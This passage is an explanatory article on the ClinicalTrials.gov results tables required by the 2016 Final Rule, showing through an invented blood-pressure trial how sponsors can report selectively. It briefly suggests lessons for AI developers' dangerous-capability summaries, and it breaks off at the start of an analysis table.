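# Required results tables on ClinicalTrials.gov, selective reporting, and what AI dangerous-capability summaries could borrow

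## Clinical trials, selective reporting and the law behind the results tables

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public website, run by the US National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where organisations register their medical trials and, for many trials, post the results. Since 18 January 2017 a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 11, has specified what a results entry must contain. Sponsors fill in fixed tables on how many participants entered and finished, what they were like at the start, how they fared on measurements chosen in advance, and what harm came to them. This regulation, known as the Final Rule, is partly a response to selective reporting, the practice of deciding what to publish according to how the results turned out. Some of the required fields make selective reporting harder, but others have little effect on it.

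AI developers have a similar problem. Many run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a major cyberattack. A dangerous-capability summary is the developer's public account of those tests and their results. Some laws now require one, but the developer largely decides what goes into it. Like a drug company, the developer designs the test, holds the data and has a financial stake in how the result reads, although it usually wants a low score where a drug company wants a large effect. Medicine has had a compulsory form for reporting results for nearly two decades, and researchers have studied what the form changed. That experience may help anyone designing a summary that is hard to slant.

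### A trial and its parts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) defines a clinical trial as a study that assigns people in advance to one or more treatments, or to none, in order to evaluate the effect on their health. The assignment follows a protocol, a written description of the trial's aims, design and methods. One responsible party must submit each trial's information to ClinicalTrials.gov. This is either the sponsor or an investigator whom the sponsor designates and who controls the data and has the right to publish them.

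The examples from here on come from an invented trial, in which a company tests a new pill for high blood pressure against a placebo, a look-alike pill with no active ingredient. The company enrols 412 people. Under the regulation, a person enrols by agreeing to take part after the informed-consent process, so enrolment comes before any treatment. Twelve people leave before they are assigned to a group, and the company assigns half of the remaining 400 to the drug and half to the placebo. Each group of 200 is an arm, which is a group that the protocol sets out in advance to receive a particular treatment or none. A comparison group is any grouping of participants that the analysts use, and it need not match the arms. For example, the company might compare older participants with younger ones.

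An outcome measure is a measurement, specified in advance, used to determine the treatment's effect. The primary outcome measure is the one the protocol ranks as most important, and it is usually used to calculate how many participants the trial needs. Secondary outcome measures are less important but are still part of the analysis plan. Any measure the company thinks of after collecting the data is post hoc. The invented trial has one registered primary outcome, "mean change in systolic pressure from baseline at 12 weeks". Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, and baseline is the reading before treatment starts.

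An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a person's participation in a trial, whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it. A participant who slips on ice and breaks a wrist has had an adverse event, and a sponsor that follows the definition cannot discard it by judging it unrelated to the drug. An adverse event is serious if it involves death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, a birth defect or a comparable medical danger.

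### Ways of reporting selectively

Once the company has the data, it can mislead readers without reporting a false number. The crudest method is to publish nothing. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Related Projects* (Zarin, Williams and colleagues, 2013), a National Library of Medicine report on building the results database, gave antidepressant trials as an example, including studies of paroxetine (Paxil) in children. The company can also use subtler methods in the trials it does publish.

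One is to leave out participants. The analysis population is the set of people whose data count towards a given result, and it can be smaller than the arm. Suppose a tenth of the drug arm stops taking the pill, mostly people it was not helping. If those who stay show an average fall of 10 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit) and those who left show no fall, the average fall across the whole arm is 9 mm Hg. Leaving out those who stopped adds 1 mm Hg to the drug's apparent effect, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that they were excluded.

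It is hard to learn from journal articles how common such exclusions are, but posted records give some idea. In *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011) treated the outcome measure as the numerator of a result and the analysis population as its denominator, and examined both. For the first primary outcome, about 31% of 684 trials with posted results reported on every participant who had started, while 24% reported on 90% or fewer. In a sample of 700 records, the number of different analysis populations per study group, depending on the outcome, averaged 2.5 and reached 25, but the median was 1, so a minority of groups raised the average considerably. A smaller denominator does not prove bias, because deciding whether an exclusion was appropriate takes a close review of the trial's methods and, even then, some judgement.

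A second method is to swap the outcome. If systolic pressure barely changed but diastolic pressure (the lower number) fell, the company can present the diastolic result as the main finding without mentioning the original plan. The 2013 report cites trials of gabapentin (Neurontin) and the cholesterol drug Vytorin as examples of altered outcomes. It also lists a related method, reporting the favourable outcomes and leaving out the unfavourable ones, and gives the painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors as the example.

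A company that registers its outcome vaguely enough can choose the analysis afterwards without swapping outcomes. Zarin and colleagues (2011) distinguished four levels of detail: the domain (such as anxiety), the specific measurement (a named rating scale), the metric for each participant (change from baseline), and the method of combining participants' results (a mean, or the share who improved by half). Of 100 primary outcomes they sampled as first registered, 61 stopped at the domain or the measurement, and only 13 reached the fourth level.

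Had the invented company registered only "blood pressure", it could later have chosen systolic or diastolic pressure, the final value or the change from baseline, a mean or the share of participants below some cut-off, and readings at 4, 8 or 12 weeks. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 candidate results. If the drug did nothing, and each candidate had an independent one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71%. The true chance would be lower because the candidates come from the same people and are far from independent, but it would still be well above 5%.

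The company's actual wording specifies the measurement, the metric, the method of combining participants' results and the time point. It does not specify the analysis population or the statistical test. Those belong in the statistical analysis plan, which sets out before the analysis how the analysts will treat the data. Researchers don't all agree on how early these details must be settled. Some think the method of combining results can wait until the data are in, as long as nobody yet knows who received which treatment.

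Finally, the company can underreport harms. It might list only the events its own doctors attributed to the drug, or only the common ones, or stop counting events on a convenient date. In 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern about a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib it had published five years earlier. Zarin and colleagues (2011) cited the case when they described the worries about unreported harms that surrounded the 2007 law.

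### From the 2007 statute to the Final Rule

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000 as a list of trials, chiefly to help people with serious illnesses find one to join. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began accepting only trials registered before the first participant enrolled, which made the registry a check on researchers. New registrations rose from about 30 a week to about 250. Readers could now compare a published article with the registered plan to see whether outcomes had been swapped, but the plan was little help if no article appeared. The few public sources of results were GlaxoSmithKline's own register, which the company had to set up under a 2004 settlement with New York's attorney general, some voluntary industry databases, and results reported under a Maine law that the state repealed in 2011.

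Congress changed this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which required sponsors of certain trials to post summary results whether or not a journal published them. The National Library of Medicine had one year to build a database for them. According to *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016), no structured, tabular, public database of trial results existed to serve as a model. The library's staff studied the companies' databases, put mock-ups online for comment and opened the new database in September 2008. Sponsors had to register trials under the new law from December 2007, post results from September 2008 and report adverse events from September 2009. European regulators later modelled their results database on the American one and aimed to keep the fields the same, with limited exceptions.

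The statute left several terms undefined and instructed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to fill in the rest by regulation, which took nine years. HHS proposed a rule in November 2014, received nearly 900 comments, and released the Final Rule in September 2016. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017, and responsible parties had until 18 April to comply.

The Final Rule partly clarifies the statute, but mostly extends it. For example, it defines a secondary outcome measure as one included in the prespecified analysis plan, so sponsors know they may leave out exploratory measures that are not. The statute had required results only for products already approved for at least one use, so a drug could fail in trials and never reach the market, leaving no public results. The Final Rule extended the requirement to unapproved products. It also requires more detail about participants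 at baseline, outcome measures and how the sponsor looked for harms, and it adds deaths from any cause and the full protocol with its statistical analysis plan.

Zarin and colleagues (2016), NIH employees explaining their own agency's rule, described the statute's requirements as a "minimum reporting data set" and said that even the extended version was a "floor". Sponsors may post more than the rule requires, post it sooner, or post results for trials the law doesn't cover. A complete record under the rule contains the basic information a reader needs to understand the results, but it can omit much of what the sponsor knows.

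The rule covers most trials of regulated drugs and devices that have a US connection and are past the earliest phase. Results are generally due a year after the last data collection for the primary outcome, and the library's staff screen entries for apparent errors. A party that fails to comply risks fines and the loss of federal grants. Even so, the FDA (2026), which regulates drugs and devices, estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the requirement had no results on the site. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Improving the fields in the tables does not help when no results are filed, so the discussion of the tables below covers only trials whose sponsors did file.

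The regulation has hardly changed since 2017. In December 2024 HHS replaced an outdated web address throughout the text, calling the change "editorial in nature" in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2024). The version in force in June 2026 shows no later amendment to the general provisions and definitions. The NIH has been changing its own policy in 2026, though not in ways that alter the results tables. That policy expects every trial the NIH funds to register and report, even where the statute does not apply. In January the NIH stopped classing basic experimental studies in humans as clinical trials, then in March it adopted a wider definition of "intervention" that brought in other research, according to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026). It has also drafted a policy on sending participants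 plain-language summaries, which the law firm Butler Snow describes in *NIH proposes new requirement to share study results with research participants*.

### Inside a results record

The 2007 law called for tables with little or no narrative, and the library took that as a design principle. A responsible party fills in an online form instead of uploading a report. The form is made up of data elements, each a single field with its own definition and often a fixed menu or a character limit. To make a table, the responsible party first names the columns, which are the arms or comparison groups, then names the rows, which are the things counted or measured, and finally enters the values.

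Some fields offer a menu, such as those for the type of average or the reason a participant left, and others take a plain number. The form calculates a few fields, such as the number of participants who did not complete, which it gets by subtracting the number who completed from the number who started. It also copies the title, description and time frame of each outcome measure from the trial's registration (Zarin et al., 2013), and the responsible party can then edit them. Short free-text boxes hold information that does not fit elsewhere, such as events before assignment. The invented company could use one to account for its twelve early leavers.

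These differences affect how easily a company can report selectively. To hide its dropouts from the calculated cell, the company would have to enter a false count of completers. The regulation forbids false or misleading submissions, with civil or criminal penalties, so this is a much bigger step than leaving a sentence out of an article. Swapping the outcome is easier because the copied text can be edited, but the company has to make the change deliberately, and a public archive keeps every earlier version of the record. Selective reporting is easiest in a free-text box, because the company can enter something true but uninformative and software cannot distinguish it from an informative answer.

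These rules govern only reporting. The preamble to the Final Rule, HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), states that the rule imposes no requirements on how sponsors design or conduct trials or on what data they must collect. The tables report the data researchers collected under the protocol. If the blood-pressure company asks all 400 participants about dizziness at every visit, it will find more dizziness than if it waits for people to complain, but it can file a complete record either way.

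## What the rule requires on participant flow and baseline characteristics

The first two tables in a results record describe the trial's participants. The participant flow table follows them from assignment to the end of the trial, and the baseline table shows what they were like before treatment. Both go back to the 2007 statute, which required demographic data, the number of patients who dropped out and the number excluded from the analysis. According to the Final Rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2016), HHS put dropouts in the flow table and exclusions with the outcome tables, where the responsible party gives the number of participants analysed for each result.

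### Participant flow

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a title and a brief description for each arm. In general, the table must include every arm to which the investigators assigned participants, and each participant appears in only one. A company that tested two doses against a placebo must therefore include the dose that people could not tolerate, not only the one it hopes to sell. When a trial assigns units smaller than a person, such as eyes or skin lesions, the responsible party must report the number of both units and participants, so that readers don't mistake 200 treated eyes for 200 patients.

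The next field is free text, for significant events between enrolment and assignment. These events can be unplanned, such as a participant withdrawing early, or part of the design. The Federal Register gives the example of a run-in period, in which all participants receive an intervention before assignment and some prove ineligible to continue. The invented blood-pressure trial had no run-in, so the company only has to mention the twelve participants who left before assignment. Readers can check that number against the enrolment given elsewhere in the record.

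A run-in can make a drug look easier to tolerate than it is. Suppose the company had given everybody the new pill for two weeks and then assigned only the people who tolerated it. Fewer participants would have left the drug arm because of side effects, and every number in the flow table would still have been accurate. The company would have had to explain the run-in in the pre-assignment field, which *Results Data Element Definitions* (2018), the official guide to the form, limited to 350 characters (the limit later rose to 500). People the investigators screened and turned away do not normally count as enrolled. Registration covers the eligibility criteria, as NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026) notes, but the flow table need not show how many people failed to meet them.

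For each arm, the company must report how many people started and how many completed. "Started" means assigned to the arm, whether or not the person received the treatment. If 200 people are assigned to the drug arm and six never take a pill, the company must still enter 200. This matters because random assignment makes the arms alike on average, and removing people afterwards can undo that. The company may add an optional row, called a milestone, to show that 194 people took at least one dose.

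"Completed" has no such definition. According to the Federal Register, its meaning "may vary, based on the specific context of the clinical trial", and HHS declined to define it further because responsible parties wanted flexibility. HHS added an optional field where they can explain how they use the term. They can also report each stage of a multi-stage trial separately, with its own start and finish.

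Reasons for leaving are optional too. A responsible party that gives them chooses from nine options: adverse event, death, lack of efficacy, loss to follow-up (the investigators can no longer reach the person), physician decision, pregnancy, protocol violation, withdrawal by the participant, and "other", which requires a brief explanation. Under the *Results Data Element Definitions*, the reasons must account for everyone who did not complete, so the responsible party cannot list participants lost to follow-up and omit those who fell ill.

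The invented company chooses to give reasons. It counts participants as completers only if they took their pills for the full 12 weeks and came to the final visit.

| Participant flow | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Started | 200 | 200 |
| Completed | 164 | 182 |
| Not completed (calculated by the form) | 36 | 18 |
| Reason: adverse event | 18 | 5 |
| Reason: death | 2 | 1 |
| Reason: lost to follow-up | 8 | 8 |
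| Reason: withdrawal by participant | 8 | 4 |

Twice as many people left the drug arm (18%) as the placebo arm (9%). Adverse events account for 13 of the 18 extra departures, withdrawals for four and deaths for one. Loss to follow-up was the same in both arms. If the drug had no effect on who left because of an adverse event, each of those 23 departures would have been about equally likely to come from either arm, since the arms were the same size, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1% of the time. Three deaths are too few to compare, and a separate mortality table counts deaths from any cause. Most likely, the drug made some people ill enough to stop taking it, but a reader would need the adverse event tables to find out how.

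The imbalance also affects how much readers should trust the blood-pressure result. If the company bases that result on completers alone, it is comparing the 82% of the drug arm who tolerated the pill with the 91% of the placebo arm who stayed. The flow table shows readers that 54 people are missing and that more of them left the drug arm because of adverse events. The company can still leave those people out of its analysis, but it cannot hide them without filing a false count.

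HHS asked for comments on the value of collecting participants' reasons for leaving, received none, and kept the reasons optional. If the company had left them out, a reader would see 36 departures against 18 but could not tell whether the pill had made people ill or had failed to help them. One commenter asked for the number of non-completers by sex. HHS agreed in the Federal Register that this could be useful but did not require it, saying that the rule does not govern what data a trial must collect.

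A company that does give reasons still decides how to classify them. Someone who quits because the pill makes them dizzy could be counted under either withdrawal or adverse event. If the company had counted ten of the 18 adverse-event departures as withdrawals, the adverse-event row would have been 8 against 5, a difference that could look like chance. The column would still have added up to 36, so the arithmetic check, which confirms only that every departure has a reason, would not have revealed the misclassification.

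The company has even more freedom in defining "completed". Suppose that 14 of the 18 people who stopped the drug because of an adverse event, and four of the five who stopped the placebo for that reason, still had their blood pressure taken at the final visit. If "completed" means attending that visit, the company enters 178 for the drug and 186 for the placebo, instead of 164 and 182. The number who did not complete falls to 22 on the drug and 14 on the placebo, and the number listed under adverse events falls to 4 and 1. Both sets of figures are accurate. Attendance is arguably the better definition for judging the blood-pressure result, because it counts everyone who had a final reading, while the number still taking the pill is a better measure of whether patients can tolerate it. Unless the company fills in the optional explanation, a reader may not know which definition it used.

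### Baseline characteristics

The baseline table shows what kind of people the results apply to and whether the arms were alike at the start. Its columns are usually the arms from the flow table, plus a total. If the analysts grouped people differently, the responsible party may use those comparison groups instead, but it must explain how they relate to the original arms.

The table opens with the overall number of baseline participants, meaning everyone whose baseline characteristics the investigators measured. This can be lower than the number assigned, for example because some people dropped out before being measured. HHS reports in the Federal Register that a review of posted records found the two numbers differed, by any amount, in 15% of trials. The form had included an optional field for explaining the difference since January 2013, and HHS cited the 15% finding when it made the explanation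 compulsory.

Suppose the invented company reported baseline characteristics only for participants who completed the trial. If older people were more likely to stop taking the drug, the drug arm would look younger than the group the company assigned to it. Under the Final Rule, the company would have to enter 164 participants where the flow table has 200, and give a reason. The reason could be as vague as "participants with available data", but readers would at least know that the description left out 36 people.

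The Code of Federal Regulations requires the baseline table to cover age, sex or gender, race, ethnicity, and any other baseline measure used to analyze the primary outcome. HHS left race and ethnicity out of its original proposal because it was concerned that trials might not routinely record them. Some commenters recommended an option to state that a trial had not collected them, and HHS adopted the requirement with that option. According to the *Results Data Element Definitions*, the race and ethnicity requirement applies to trials with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017, so older records may lack these rows.

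The responsible party must post baseline data for every measure used in analyzing the primary outcome, which lets readers partly check the analysis. In a Federal Register example close to the invented trial, an outcome compares people's blood pressure after six weeks of treatment, so the responsible party must post their blood pressure at baseline. If the company adjusts its result for body weight, it must also post body weight for each arm, and readers can see how much the arms differed in weight at baseline.

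HHS first proposed requiring the baseline measures used in analyzing any outcome, then narrowed this to those used for primary outcomes. The company can leave out measures it took but did not use. If 25% of the placebo arm and 10% of the drug arm smoked, and the analysts ignored smoking, the company would not have to post either figure. An imbalance that nobody adjusted for is more likely to distort the result than one the analysts dealt with. HHS reasoned that only the people running a trial know which characteristics matter in it, so it left the choice of additional measures to the responsible party.

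### Categories for age, sex and race

Responsible parties can report age as an average, in three preset bands, or in bands of their own. The rule as published in the Federal Register put people aged exactly 18 or 65 in the middle preset band, but the 2018 definitions put those aged 18 in the youngest band and those aged 65 in the oldest.

For sex and gender, the responsible party can use the fixed categories female and male or define its own. HHS had proposed the word "gender" but changed it to "sex/gender" so that data on either would meet the requirement. For race and ethnicity, the responsible party can use the standard federal classification from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), define its own categories to match how the trial collected the information, or select "not collected".

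The regulation still used the term "sex/gender" on 4 June 2026. NIH replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" in its separate policy on including women and minorities in research to comply with Executive Order 14168, and updated race and ethnicity there to match OMB's standard, but this does not amend the Final Rule. OMB must periodically approve the ClinicalTrials.gov forms. NIH's *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026) describes the latest request as a revision but mentions no change to the sex or race categories. It estimates that a first results submission takes 40 hours.

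### The filled baseline table and its checks

The invented company measured all 400 participants at baseline. Its protocol combined race and ethnicity in a single question with four possible answers, so the company uses the customised option to report them.

| Baseline measure | Measure type | Drug | Placebo | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall number of baseline participants | | 200 | 200 | 400 |
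| Age, years | Mean (standard deviation) | 58.2 (10.2) | 57.6 (10.5) | 57.9 (10.3) |
| Sex: female | Count of participants | 94 | 98 | 192 |
| Sex: male | Count of participants | 106 | 102 | 208 |
| Race/ethnicity: White | Count of participants | 128 | 131 | 259 |
| Race/ethnicity: Black | Count of participants | 42 | 39 | 81 |
| Race/ethnicity: Asian | Count of participants | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Race/ethnicity: other or unknown | Count of participants | 12 | 9 | 21 |
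| Systolic pressure, mm Hg | Mean (standard deviation) | 152.4 (11.8) | 151.8 (12.1) | 152.1 (11.9) |

The arms are similar on every row. That makes it less likely that more people left the drug arm because they were older or had higher blood pressure at the start, and more likely that the drug was responsible. The arms could still differ on something the company did not post, such as kidney disease.

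For each measure, the responsible party must choose a measure type from a fixed menu: a count of participants, a count of units, a plain number, a mean, a median, or one of three specialised averages (least squares mean, geometric mean and geometric least squares mean). The party must also choose a measure of dispersion, which shows how widely individual values are spread: the standard deviation, the inter-quartile range (the span of the middle half of the values) or the full range. "Not applicable" is available only for counts and plain numbers. Neither menu has an "other" option, though a free-text description can add detail.

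HHS dropped "log mean" from the menu after finding that only three of more than 22,000 records with posted results had used it for a baseline measure, all incorrectly. It added the two "count" options because "number" was ambiguous, since an entry of 45 could mean 45 participants or 45% of them. According to the Federal Register, unambiguous labels also help software read the data correctly.

The baseline dispersion menu also leaves out the standard error, so the company cannot select it. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as the group grows, and reporting it is a common way of making a group look more uniform than it is. In the drug arm, the standard deviation of systolic pressure is 11.8 mm Hg, but the standard error is only 11.8 ÷ √200, or about 0.8 mm Hg. A hurried reader could take the smaller figure to mean that everyone started with nearly the same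 blood pressure.

The system can also check some of the counts. A responsible party may mark a list of categories as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that each participant belongs to exactly one. The system can then test whether the category counts add up to the number of baseline participants. In the drug arm, the four race and ethnicity rows add up to 200 (128 + 42 + 18 + 12). If the company left out the 12 people listed as other or unknown, the total would be 188 and the system could flag the gap. In 2025 the National Library of Medicine (NLM) described a modernised entry system with error icons and checks that make such problems easier to spot.

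In a list of medicines that participants took before the trial, one person might appear three times and another not at all, so the form lets the responsible party enter such lists as ordinary rows, which do not have to add up to the total. This leaves a gap in the check for measures that a company defines itself. If a company reported smoking history as percentages in ordinary rows, it could leave out the people whose history it did not know, and the sum check would not apply.

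## What the rule requires on outcomes and statistical analyses

The outcome tables show how participants fared on the measurements the researchers planned, so a company has the most to gain from selective reporting here. The 2007 statute required a table of values for every primary and secondary outcome measure, with the results of "scientifically appropriate" tests of statistical significance. The Final Rule specifies what each table must contain and which tests the company must report. The form builds the tables from the outcomes the company registered early in the trial, so the tables limit selective reporting only to the extent that the company registered those outcomes precisely.

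### Four levels of detail in an outcome

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the responsible party must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. That deadline falls before anyone in the invented blood-pressure trial can have a 12-week reading. For each primary and secondary outcome, the registration must give a name, a description of the metric and the time points. The preamble in the Federal Register gives the example of systolic blood pressure, reported as a mean value, 24 weeks after treatment begins.

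A registration can name an outcome and still leave many choices about how to measure and report it. In their 2011 article, Zarin and colleagues used a trial of an anxiety treatment to show how each of their four levels of detail narrows those choices.

| Level | What it settles | Options in the anxiety example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | The condition or trait | Anxiety |
| 2. Specific measurement | The instrument | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, Beck Anxiety Inventory or Fear Questionnaire |
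| 3. Specific metric | The figure for each participant | Final score, change from baseline, or time until some event |
| 4. Method of aggregation | The figure for each group | Mean, median, share whose score fell by at least 50%, or share whose score fell by at least 8 points |

A full specification also needs a time point, such as 12 weeks.

The fourth level can decide the result. Suppose half the people on an anxiety drug improve by 16 points and the other half do not improve at all, while everyone on the placebo improves by 7 points. The mean improvement is 8 points on the drug and 7 on the placebo, which is hardly a difference. But 50% of the drug group improves by at least 8 points, compared with nobody on the placebo. A company that registered only "change from baseline on the Hamilton scale" could report either comparison and still match its registration.

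Registrations have become more precise. Of the 100 primary outcomes that Zarin and colleagues sampled for the 2011 article, 36 named only a domain. *Outcome Measures and Statistical Analyses* (2024), a set of training slides by the National Library of Medicine, compares that sample with 101 outcomes from a 2017 article. None of the later outcomes named only a domain, and the share that specified the method of aggregation, the fourth level, rose from 13% to 45%. The share with a specific time point rose to 94%, from 72% according to the 2011 article or 63% according to the slides. The 2017 article appeared too early for the Final Rule to explain these changes.

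The invented company's registered outcome specifies all four levels and the time point, so the company has much less room for selective reporting than most sponsors had in 2011.

### What each table contains

HHS treats every combination of metric and time point as a separate outcome measure. A mean and a median count as two outcomes, and readings at 3, 6 and 9 months count as three. According to the Federal Register, HHS wanted to tell similar measures apart and to make sure sponsors report results for all of them as specified in advance. For the blood-pressure company, the change at 8 weeks is therefore a separate outcome from the primary one and needs its own table and label.

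The label can be primary, secondary, other pre-specified, or post hoc. "Other pre-specified" covers measurements the researchers planned but did not rank as primary or secondary. The rule requires tables only for primary and secondary outcomes. A company can add tables for the other two types, but it has to label them.

This leaves a gap for exploratory measures, which do not count as secondary outcomes. If the blood-pressure company lists kidney function as an exploratory measure in its protocol, it can measure it in all 400 people and post nothing about it. Some commenters worried that the proposed rule would require them to report exploratory analyses, and HHS assured them that it would not. But a company has to classify the measure before it sees the data, when it can only guess which results it will later want to leave out.

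A company can also register a great many outcomes, since the form sets no maximum. Among the 2,178 trials with posted results that Zarin and colleagues examined, 20% had more than two primary outcomes and 5% had more than five. One trial had 71 primary outcomes, and another had 122 secondary outcomes. With that many outcomes, one may well look like a success by chance. Each outcome needs a table, so readers of the record can at least count the ones that failed.

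Besides its name, metric, time point and type, each outcome table must have:

- the arms or comparison groups, with an explanation if they differ from the arms in the flow table;
- the number of participants analysed in each group;
- the reason, if that number differs from the number assigned;
- the type of figure, such as a mean or a count of participants;
- a measure of how spread out the values are or how precise the figure is;
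- the unit;
- the results themselves.

In general, the groups must include every arm or comparison group in the protocol or statistical analysis plan. A company that tested two doses cannot leave out the one that failed. It may report the two doses as a single group if it analysed them that way, but it must explain how it formed the group.

Each outcome has its own number of participants analysed. People drop out over time, so fewer usually have a reading at 12 weeks than at 8. The National Library of Medicine advises responsible parties to post separate outcome measures for separate time points, partly so that each has an accurate analysis population. The company must explain any shortfall in a short free-text box, but the explanation can be as vague as in the baseline table, and nobody has to approve it.

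For outcomes, the rule adds the standard error and confidence intervals at several levels to the measures of spread available for baseline characteristics, because readers of an outcome table want to know how precisely the trial measured the average, not only how much people varied. A company can choose to report the standard error, which is smaller than the standard deviation, but readers can see from the label which one it used.

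Each outcome can have only one unit, so a company cannot put blood pressure and heart rate in the same table. Administrators at the University of California, San Francisco, who help researchers there file their records, often find outcome measures in the wrong format, according to a UCSF newsletter. Staff at the National Library of Medicine also look for entries that make no sense. Zarin and colleagues give the example of an outcome described as "time to disease progression" with results of 42 and 21 participants instead of a number of months or days. Staff can catch an impossible value, such as a mean of 263 hours of sleep per day, but they have no independent copy of the trial's data, so they cannot tell whether a plausible figure is true. They also cannot tell from a plausible table whether the company picked its analysis after seeing the results.

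### Tables copied from the registration

The ClinicalTrials.gov form copies in the registered outcomes, so a company starts with a table to fill in for each one. To leave one out, the company has to do something about its table, whereas someone writing a journal article can just not mention the outcome.

An outcome with no data still needs a table. The company enters zero for the number of participants analysed in each group and explains why. It can leave out the unit and the type of figure, but the outcome's name, metric, time point and type remain on the public page. HHS had this in mind mainly for trials that stop early. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) reported that 905 of 7,646 trials with posted results (12%) had stopped early, and that 68% of those had stopped for reasons other than the data they had gathered.

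If a trial enrols far fewer people than planned but collects some data, the sponsor must post the data. HHS does not expect a statistical analysis, because so few participants would make it unreliable. One commenter wanted HHS to require sponsors to explain the limitations of such data. HHS kept the explanation optional, reasoning that readers could see the problem if the public record showed both planned and actual enrolment.

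A table may also lack results because they are not due yet. Some secondary outcomes take longer to measure than the primary one, and the company has a year from the last measurement of each to post its results. Until then, the company is asked to give the month and year when it expects to post them.

The weakness of the copied tables is that companies can edit them. ClinicalTrials.gov's *Outcome Measure Data Preparation Checklist* describes them as available "to use and edit". HHS allowed this so that companies could clarify the wording for readers, but companies can also change a time frame from 12 weeks to 8. They can also edit the registration itself at any time before they file results, and the system will then copy the edited version.

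The regulation requires sponsors to update their registrations with any changes at least once a year, and again when they first submit results. If they have to tell participants about a protocol amendment, they must update the registration within 30 days of the ethics board's approval. The rule allows changes to outcomes because trials can change for good reasons, such as a measuring device that turns out to be unreliable. A registration that no longer matched the trial would also mislead people. The rule relies on the public archive of earlier versions to show what changed. It does not require sponsors to state why they made a change or whether they had seen any results when they made it.

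### Which statistical analyses a company must post

The averages in an outcome table do not tell readers whether a difference between the arms could be due to chance. For that they need a statistical analysis. The statute required the results of "scientifically appropriate" tests without defining the term, and HHS had to decide which tests those were. It avoided judging the science. Under the Final Rule, a company must post an analysis of a primary or secondary outcome if any one of these conditions applies:

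1. The company specified the analysis in advance, in the protocol or the statistical analysis plan, and carried it out.
2. The company made the analysis public before submitting results for the primary outcome.
3. The company carried out the analysis on a primary outcome because the FDA asked for it, again before submitting those results.

The first condition, which covers the ordinary case, applies only to analyses that the company performed. If a company planned an unflattering test but never ran it, it doesn't have to post anything for it, and readers would have to find the omission by checking the uploaded statistical analysis plan. The condition also excludes analyses that the plan calls exploratory, even if they concern the primary outcome.

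The second condition prevents a company from publicizing an analysis but leaving it out of its ClinicalTrials.gov record. "Public" means available in writing, including in a journal article, conference abstract or press release. HHS reasoned that a company that publishes an analysis has implicitly judged it appropriate, though HHS did not endorse that judgement. One passage in the preamble limits the condition to primary outcomes, but another includes secondary outcomes as well. A company need not add an analysis that it first announces after filing its results.

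The third condition could cover analyses that the company would rather not show, since the FDA may request a test because it doubts the company's own. One commenter objected that such analyses might contain confidential commercial information, but HHS kept the requirement for primary outcomes.

In all three cases, the company has to post an analysis only if it relies on the data in the posted outcome tables. The Federal Register gives the example of the FDA asking for an analysis of the primary outcome in a different set of participants, which the company would generally not have to post. HHS argued that readers cannot interpret a test without the summary data behind it. But the company decides which participants its posted table covers. If it posts a table of completers only, and the FDA then asks for an analysis of everyone assigned to treatment, this limit appears to let the company leave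 out that analysis.

For each analysis, the company must identify the groups it compared and the type of comparison. Most trials test superiority, meaning whether one treatment is better than another. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one, and the company defines "slightly" by setting a margin. If the results are compatible with a new blood pressure pill being up to 4 mm Hg worse than an old one, the pill passes with a margin of 5 mm Hg but fails with a margin of 3. The company must therefore post the margin, along with the calculation of how many participants the trial needed. It must do the same for equivalence trials, which test whether two treatments differ by less than a margin in either direction. One commenter wanted companies to state the margin at registration, before they had any results. HHS agreed that the information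 could be valuable but decided that it didn't justify the extra burden at that stage.

The company must then give either a p-value and the name of the procedure that produced it, or an estimate of the effect, such as the difference between two means. If it calculated a confidence interval for the estimate, it must give that too. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of trials. The form also has an "other" option for analyses that fit neither format.

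The rule requires only one or the other, so a company can post a p-value without an interval, or an estimate without a p-value. A p-value alone does not show the size of the effect, but readers can usually calculate the difference from the averages in the table.

The form has optional comment boxes for details that affect what a p-value means, such as the threshold the company set in advance and whether it adjusted for testing several outcomes. The four-way type label applies to the outcome, not the test. If the blood-pressure company measures its registered outcome exactly as planned, tries five statistical tests and publishes the best one, the outcome is still correctly labeled "primary". HHS noted that a company may choose to use the free-text fields to say whether an analysis was pre-specified or post hoc, but a company that went looking for a better p-value has little reason to do so.

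### A preferred result in the invented trial

Suppose the blood-pressure company took readings at 8 and 12 weeks, and the drug's effect faded between the two. In its statistical analysis plan, the company planned to compare all 400 participants at 12 weeks with a two-sided t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, and to count anyone who did not complete the trial as having no change from baseline. Statisticians have better ways to handle missing readings, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.

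After seeing the data, the company could change which reading it uses and whether it includes the 36 people on the drug and 18 on the placebo who did not complete the trial. The table gives the difference between the drug and the placebo for each combination of these choices. A negative figure means blood pressure fell further on the drug.

| Participants analysed (drug, placebo) | At 12 weeks | At 8 weeks |
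|---|---:|---:|
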